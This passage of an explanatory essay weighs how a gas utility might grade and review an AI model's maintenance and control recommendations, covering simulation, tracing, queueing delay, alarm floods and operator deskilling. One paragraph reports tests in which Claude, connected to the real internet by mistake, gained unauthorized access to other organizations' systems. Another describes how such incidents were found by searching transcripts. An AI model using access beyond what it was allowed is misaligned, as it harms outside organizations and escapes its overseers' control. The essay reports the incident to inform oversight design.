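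The task was also rare. Between 2022 and September 2023, Boeing recorded workers opening or removing a plug on only six airplanes, at a factory that built at least about 30 a month. This count excludes any unrecorded openings. The only door specialist with experience of the job was on leave when workers opened the plug on the Alaska Airlines jet. A company may therefore have the least practice applying its rules to unusual jobs, which need them most. An AI system could probably apply a 50-page instruction more consistently than a hurried mechanic, but only if it received information that someone was opening the plug.

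Reviewing one type of action at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, it may be safe to raise station 14's setpoint slightly, or to isolate its relief valve for an afternoon while another valve protects the station, but unsafe to do both during a cold spell when the other valve is due for repair. Forty types of action make 780 possible pairs, and few companies would review them all. The utility could concentrate on the pairs that affect the same protection layer.

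### Testing the action on a model of the plant

A simulation can account for combinations, because it starts from the current state of the equipment and calculates what a proposed action would do. It works best for control commands, where engineers understand the physics and the result appears within minutes. It is much less useful for a deferral, whose consequences depend on slow wear and on whether a resident who smells gas calls the company.

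A simulation that takes its starting values from a faulty sensor will usually repeat the sensor's error. Suppose the pressure at station 14 must stay below 4 bar, and the assistant proposes raising the setpoint from 3.4 to 3.6 bar. The change is harmless if the sensor is accurate, but if it reads 0.5 bar too low, the true pressure is already 3.9 bar and would rise to 4.1. The utility should therefore run the simulation several times, each time assuming a different hidden fault, and grade the action by the worst plausible result. The dispatcher would have to review more actions, but the simulation would no longer depend entirely on one sensor.

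Engineers can also leave the mechanism that matters out of a simulation. After the Alaska Airlines accident, an analysis of flight data showed that vibration and flexing in normal flight could greatly reduce the effective weight of a plug without bolts, which let it creep upward. Investigators also removed the bolts from the plug on the other side of the airplane and estimated that it took more than 150 pounds of force to push it upward. A simulation that included only steady forces would probably have missed the creep, and one built from Boeing's records would have included all four bolts.

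The people running a simulation must also make sure that it is not connected to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. At a utility, the equivalent would be a trial command that reached a working valve.

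### Following an output to its destination

The third method is to trace who or what will use an output. For example, if a maintenance record feeds the scheduling software, an entry that can change an inspection date should get the same approval as a direct request to change the date, even if the assistant presents the entry as a summary.

The utility can trace what happens to an AI recommendation better than the company that supplies the model can. Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls and had no reliable way to link the separate requests that make up one agent's work. It also couldn't see what customers did with the results, so a person might have later reviewed the work of an agent that seemed to act alone. The utility runs the assistant, the scheduling software and the dispatch queue, so it could attach an identifier to each AI-written entry and carry it through to the work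 order. The identifier would be lost if a planner read the entry and repeated it over the phone.

Tracing an incident after the event can be slow even with complete logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access to outside systems and found three incidents. A fourth happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

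A missing record cannot be traced, but other systems may show that it should exist. Boeing's staff coordinated work in a tool that was separate from the official production records. On September 17, someone wrote there that any removal needed a record first, and the next day someone wrote that a mechanic was opening the door. Because these messages were outside the official records, they did not trigger an inspection. Software that compared the two systems might have flagged an open door without a removal record. Current language models should be good at this kind of comparison, and checking a false alarm would take only a few minutes. At station 14, similar software could look for any relief valve test without a later entry confirming that the manual valve was open.

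Tracing shows where an output goes, but not how much harm it could do there. The utility would still need a hazard review to decide that a changed inspection date matters more than a changed paint order. I expect the review to be the main way to judge harm from deferrals and records, and simulation to be more useful for setpoints.

### Data that would settle the question

Graded approval can fail in two ways, because the utility may leave a dangerous recommendation out of the queue or the dispatcher may approve one that is in it. If s is the share of dangerous errors that reach the queue and c is the dispatcher's catch rate for that queue, then

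**share of dangerous errors stopped = s × c**

Suppose dispatchers catch 90 percent of errors in a short queue but only 60 percent when they have to review everything. Grading is then safer only if s is above 67 percent. If the utility's grades put half of the dangerous errors in the queue, approval would stop 45 percent of all dangerous errors, compared with 60 percent under universal approval. The field trial described earlier would measure c, but the utility would need separate data to estimate s.

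A test of the three methods could start with old maintenance jobs, including some that led to accidents or failed inspections and many that caused no trouble. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would grade each job with one of the methods, using the information available at the time. If the dispatcher has time for 20 of 300 recommendations, the test should compare how many of the harmful jobs each method ranks in the top 7 percent. The sample should include jobs with missing or wrong records, and jobs where technicians found hidden faults before anyone was hurt. Otherwise, the test would favor methods that recognize only obvious dangers.

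Old jobs can't show how people will use a new assistant's output, so the utility should also follow a random sample of outputs it has graded as harmless. Someone would trace each one to the equipment and physically inspect the equipment. By the arithmetic used for the assistant's clean record, finding no serious effect in 3,000 such outputs would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the assistant produces 100,000 outputs graded as harmless a year, that rate could still mean up to 100 serious mistakes, so the sample might have to be larger.

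The utility would have to keep the outputs and their grades until someone next tests the equipment. For a relief valve that technicians test once a year, it would need to keep them for well over a year. Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days, so by the time of the accident it had no footage of who had closed the door plug.

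## What approval costs in delay, attention and skill

Approval would delay physical work even if the approver caught every error, and the delay is sometimes dangerous. Approval also takes attention from the dispatcher's other work, and years of it may change what the dispatcher can notice. Supporters of universal approval tend to accept these drawbacks for the sake of safety, while supporters of the other two views think that, past some point, more approval makes the work less safe.

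### Waiting for a decision

Suppose requests reach one dispatcher at random times and take five minutes each on average, so the dispatcher could handle 12 an hour without a break. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary randomly, the average time from request to decision in minutes is

**60 / (12 − requests per hour)**

| Requests per hour | Share of the dispatcher's time in use | Average time to a decision |
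|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 adds a tenth more work but doubles the wait, because the dispatcher can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. The 300 daily recommendations in the earlier example would come to 12.5 an hour if spread over 24 hours. If only the 20 most dangerous needed approval, the average time to a decision would be about 14 minutes, even with 12 minutes of checking for each.

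An hour's wait hardly matters for a routine inspection at station 14, because the visit is days away, but it matters a great deal if a resident has just reported a smell of gas and the assistant recommends sending a crew. At 11 requests an hour, that recommendation would have a 37 percent chance of waiting more than an hour and a 14 percent chance of waiting more than two.

Grading requests by urgency lets a gas company consider a reported leak before routine inspections. If one request an hour is urgent and goes to the front of the line, its average time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to 10, while the average for routine requests rises from 60 minutes to 65. This is a strong argument for grading, but the benefit depends on accurate grades, because a leak that the software labeled routine would also take an average of 65 minutes.

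Supporters of universal approval could hire a second dispatcher instead. With two people sharing the 11 requests, the average time to a decision would fall to about six minutes. Each would spend less than half of the shift reviewing requests, though, and a manager looking for savings might soon change that arrangement.

Delay also weakens the case for reviewing a recommendation to send a crew to a reported gas smell, since the review can save at most a $300 trip. If an explosion would cost $10 million, the expected cost of a half-hour delay is more than $300 once the leak's chance of exploding exceeds 6 in 100,000 per hour. The utility could send the crew at once and let the dispatcher call it back, instead of relying on a default timer.

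### Evidence from emergency calls

Emergency call centers have the same queueing problem on a larger scale. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in a 2024 fact sheet that during a surge, all 911 calls go through the same queue, however urgent they are.

New Orleans uses an AI agent to take some callers out of that queue, as Tyler (2026) reported in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*. The city's operators handle over a thousand emergency calls a day, and a single car crash can produce many of them. The agent answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash already reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash, and any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human. The agent tells callers who say yes that the center knows about the crash and that they should stay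 on the line if they were involved or know something more.

Nobody approves the agent's decisions, but the decisions are narrow, and the agent sends callers to a person when it doesn't recognize their answers. The most worrying error would be if someone calling about a second crash around the corner said "yes" about the first one. The call center describes the tool as a success, but Tyler reports no figures for time saved or calls misjudged.

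A gas utility could use a similar tool when ten neighbors report the same smell. The utility would have to be more careful about what it counts as a duplicate, since a report from three houses farther away may mean the gas is spreading.

Another way to save time is to leave out a check. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a 911 center in a city of 900,000 people that uses machine translation for text messages so that it can respond faster to people who speak little English. No human translator checks the output at the time or afterwards. A dispatcher reads every message and decides what to do, but a dispatcher who can't read the original has no way to notice a mistranslated symptom or address.

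Controlled studies have not yet shown that AI improves dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021. Only two were randomized trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch outcomes. Eleven studies developed models on past calls, but none of those tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether the model's probabilities were accurate. Only two of the 18 studies relied mainly on a large language model, so the review provides little evidence about what current models could do.

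More figures on misjudged cases come from primary care, where patients describe their symptoms to an AI tool and usually have more time. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that these tools rated 2 to 17 percent of cases as less urgent than they were, and 8 to 29 percent as more urgent. None of the studies reported a serious injury caused by the AI. The tools overrated urgency more often than they underrated it, which is safer for patients but creates more work for staff.

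### Alarm floods

Control room operators faced too many alarms long before AI. Two widely used industry guides, EEMUA 191 in Britain and ISA-18.2 in the United States, treat about six alarms an hour as an acceptable average for one operator and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. In an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them.

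The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 is the standard example of alarm overload. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up in the plant for hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every five seconds for each of them. The alarms included the information they needed, but they had no time to find it.

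By these guidelines, a dispatcher who reviews 12 AI requests an hour reaches the limit before handling any real alarms. Catch rates may also fall over a long session. Many requests can also arrive at once, as they did from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. At the gas utility, a cold front that lowered the pressure at 40 stations could produce 40 proposed setpoint changes within a minute.

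AI can give operators more alarms to handle as well as more approvals. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead them into further mistakes, or cause needless shutdowns.

### Why most alerts can be false

An accurate detector still produces mostly false alerts if the fault it looks for is rare. Suppose the gas utility checks 10,000 pressure sensors, of which 10 are stuck. Its detector flags 99 percent of stuck sensors and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones. It will flag about 10 stuck sensors and about 100 healthy ones, so only about 9 percent of its alerts are right. A dispatcher who dismissed every alert without looking would be correct about 91 percent of the time but would miss every stuck sensor.

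A simple second check can remove most of the false alerts. If the utility compares each flagged sensor with a separate gauge, and this check is as accurate as the first and fails for unrelated reasons, about 10 true alerts and one false one remain. Then 91 percent of the alerts that reach the dispatcher are correct.

A Norwegian project shows how large the effect can be with a real model. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model on recorded calls to the emergency center in Bergen. The model combined a transcript of each call with the patient's hospital records and prescriptions. It detected 81.0 percent of strokes and correctly cleared 79.6 percent of the other calls. But 23 percent of the test calls were strokes, a much higher share than the center normally receives. The second column below applies the same accuracy to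 the roughly 56,000 calls the center handles in a year, of which about 415 concern strokes that its staff are the first to assess.

| | Test calls | A normal year |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,980 | 56,000 |
| Strokes | 684 | About 415 |
| Correct alerts | About 554 | About 340 |
| False alerts | About 468 | About 11,300 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **54%** | **3%** |

The yearly figures are rough, partly because the test excluded some kinds of calls, such as those about children. The researchers also haven't tuned the model yet. They set it to alert whenever the estimated probability of stroke was above 50 percent, and a higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more strokes.

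The yearly total averages about 32 alerts a day for the whole center, well below the guideline limit for a single operator. Staying under that limit therefore doesn't ensure that alerts are worth reading.

The model could still be valuable. It detected 9 of 14 strokes that the center's staff had missed, presumably in part because it had medical records that the staff could not easily see. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the model and the staff make different mistakes. The model was less useful for correcting the staff's false alarms, ruling out stroke in only 9 of 41.

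Whether alerts help also depends on what people do with them. Dispatchers fail to recognize up to a quarter of cardiac arrests in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. In a randomized trial in Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) used a model that flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 emergency calls as possible cardiac arrests. About one in eight of the flagged calls was a confirmed arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognized 93.1 percent of these arrests, compared with 90.5 percent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

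Some aircraft maintenance alerts continue after the problem has mostly gone. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes alerts for a 737 MAX cooling-air valve whose seal tended to tear. The supplier has since modified the valve so that it fails much less often. Boeing is turning off the old alerts for airlines that report having made the change, but there are so many valves to modify that the process has taken years and is not finished. The engineers warn that a company that never retires its alerts can tire its operators and make them distrust its other alerts.

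They also say that companies often measure an alert's performance too early or not at all. They suggest starting with the alerts that operators reject or let expire, because these are easy to count and probably poor. Engineers can then do the slower work of checking how often an alert was right and how many faults it missed.

Judging usefulness by how often people act on a recommendation would be risky for approval requests. An airline has to spend money to act on an alert, so acting on it is some evidence that the alert was useful. But a dispatcher can accept a deferral with one click, so a high acceptance rate could mean either that the assistant is good or that dispatchers are approving requests without reading them.

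### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can weaken the skills of the people who supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. But the operator has had less practice, since the machine handles normal operation.

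Bainbridge thought the first operators of an automated plant would cope fairly well because they had learned the work by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. The problem grows as the automation improves, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

This could happen at the gas utility without anyone noticing. A dispatcher who spent ten years planning visits from gauge histories may recognize that a perfectly flat line is suspicious. A dispatcher hired after the assistant arrived may have read thousands of "pressure is normal" summaries but few gauge histories. CISA and its partners similarly say that operators in industrial plants that use AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually and may miss critical information whenever the AI misses it.

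The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the video during the examination. The centers still did some colonoscopies without the AI, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before it was introduced. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

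| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centers introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After they introduced it | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying, particularly after so short a time, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centers were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI, and a rushed doctor may find less with or without AI.

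The result probably applies best to technicians who search for faults by eye, for example with a camera that highlights corrosion. Like the doctors, they could come to rely on the highlights and search less carefully without them. It is weaker evidence about repair skills, since the AI did not perform any part of the colonoscopy. Technicians could be worse off than the doctors in one way, because the doctors kept doing examinations throughout, while technicians will see fewer regulators of any kind if the assistant defers many visits.

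The result also matters for a dispatcher who always works with the assistant. The value of approval comes from the dispatcher's ability to disagree for good reasons, which requires the same independent judgment that the doctors may have been losing.

### Whether approval keeps people in practice

Supporters of universal approval can reasonably reply that someone who decides on every recommendation stays involved in the work, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who may sit for weeks in front of a system that needs no intervention. Reviewing every recommendation also gives the reviewer more practice with faults. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 rests on a stuck sensor, a dispatcher who reviews all 300 a day will see one about every three days, while one who reviews a random 20 a day will see one about every 50 days. A well-graded queue would contain more of them, but a stuck sensor is the kind of fault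 that grading can miss.

However, a dispatcher learns nothing from a stuck sensor if nobody finds out that it was stuck, and most wrong deferrals cause no accident. Accepting or rejecting a finished recommendation is also only practice at judging whether an explanation is plausible, while in an emergency the dispatcher has to work out from the readings what has gone wrong. I doubt that 300 quick approvals a day would preserve that skill, but 20 decisions made before seeing the AI's answer, and followed by a technician's findings, might preserve it.

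Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Similarly, a dispatcher could plan one morning a week without the assistant at little risk, with software comparing the dispatcher's plan to the assistant's before any crew left.

Simulators have become much easier to build. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe a system that lets Nashville's emergency call-takers practice on AI-generated calls. Preparing one new call-taker can require up to 720 hours of one-on-one instruction, or 18 working weeks of an experienced colleague's time, and many centers are more than 25 percent short of staff. Over six months, 190 people used the system in 1,120 sessions, about six each. This shows that a busy center can fit the practice in, but the figures don't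 measure how much skill it preserves.

A gas utility could build similar exercises from its own records, including those from the weeks before past leaks. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Exercises can still keep dispatchers in the habit of reading the evidence, which is their best chance of handling an unfamiliar fault.

### Finding the right amount of approval

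The field trial described earlier would show how catch rates change with queue length. To decide how long the queue should be, the utility would also need to measure how approval affects delay, attention and skill.

| What to measure | What would be a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time from request to decision, separately for urgent and routine requests, including the slowest 5 percent | Urgent requests wait behind routine ones, or waits grow sharply in cold weather |
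| Requests and alarms combined, per dispatcher, in each ten minutes | More than two for hours at a time, or more than ten at any time |
| Share of alerts that technicians confirm, and the number of faults they find without an alert | Few confirmed alerts, or many faults that no alert had flagged |
| Dispatchers' accuracy on test cases without the assistant | A decline from one year to the next, or much lower scores among recent hires |

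Waiting times matter even for requests that aren't urgent, because each one delays the others. In the simple queue with no priorities, one more request an hour adds far more waiting than its own. At around 6 requests an hour, each extra one adds about 20 minutes of waiting across the whole queue. At 10 an hour it adds three hours, and at 11 it adds 12 hours. A harmless request could therefore cause more delay than any other in the queue, even if the manager who adds it expects it to cause none.

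The utility could use this to set the length of the queue. It would rank requests by how much harm a review is likely to prevent, then remove them from the bottom until the next review would prevent more harm than the delay it adds would cause. The queue might need to be shorter when the network is under strain, such as on a freezing night, than on a mild afternoon.

Loss of skill would be the slowest of these effects to appear. The utility would need about 200 test cases each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. Ten dispatchers could complete 20 cases each, but the first round has to take place before the assistant arrives to give the utility a baseline for later scores.
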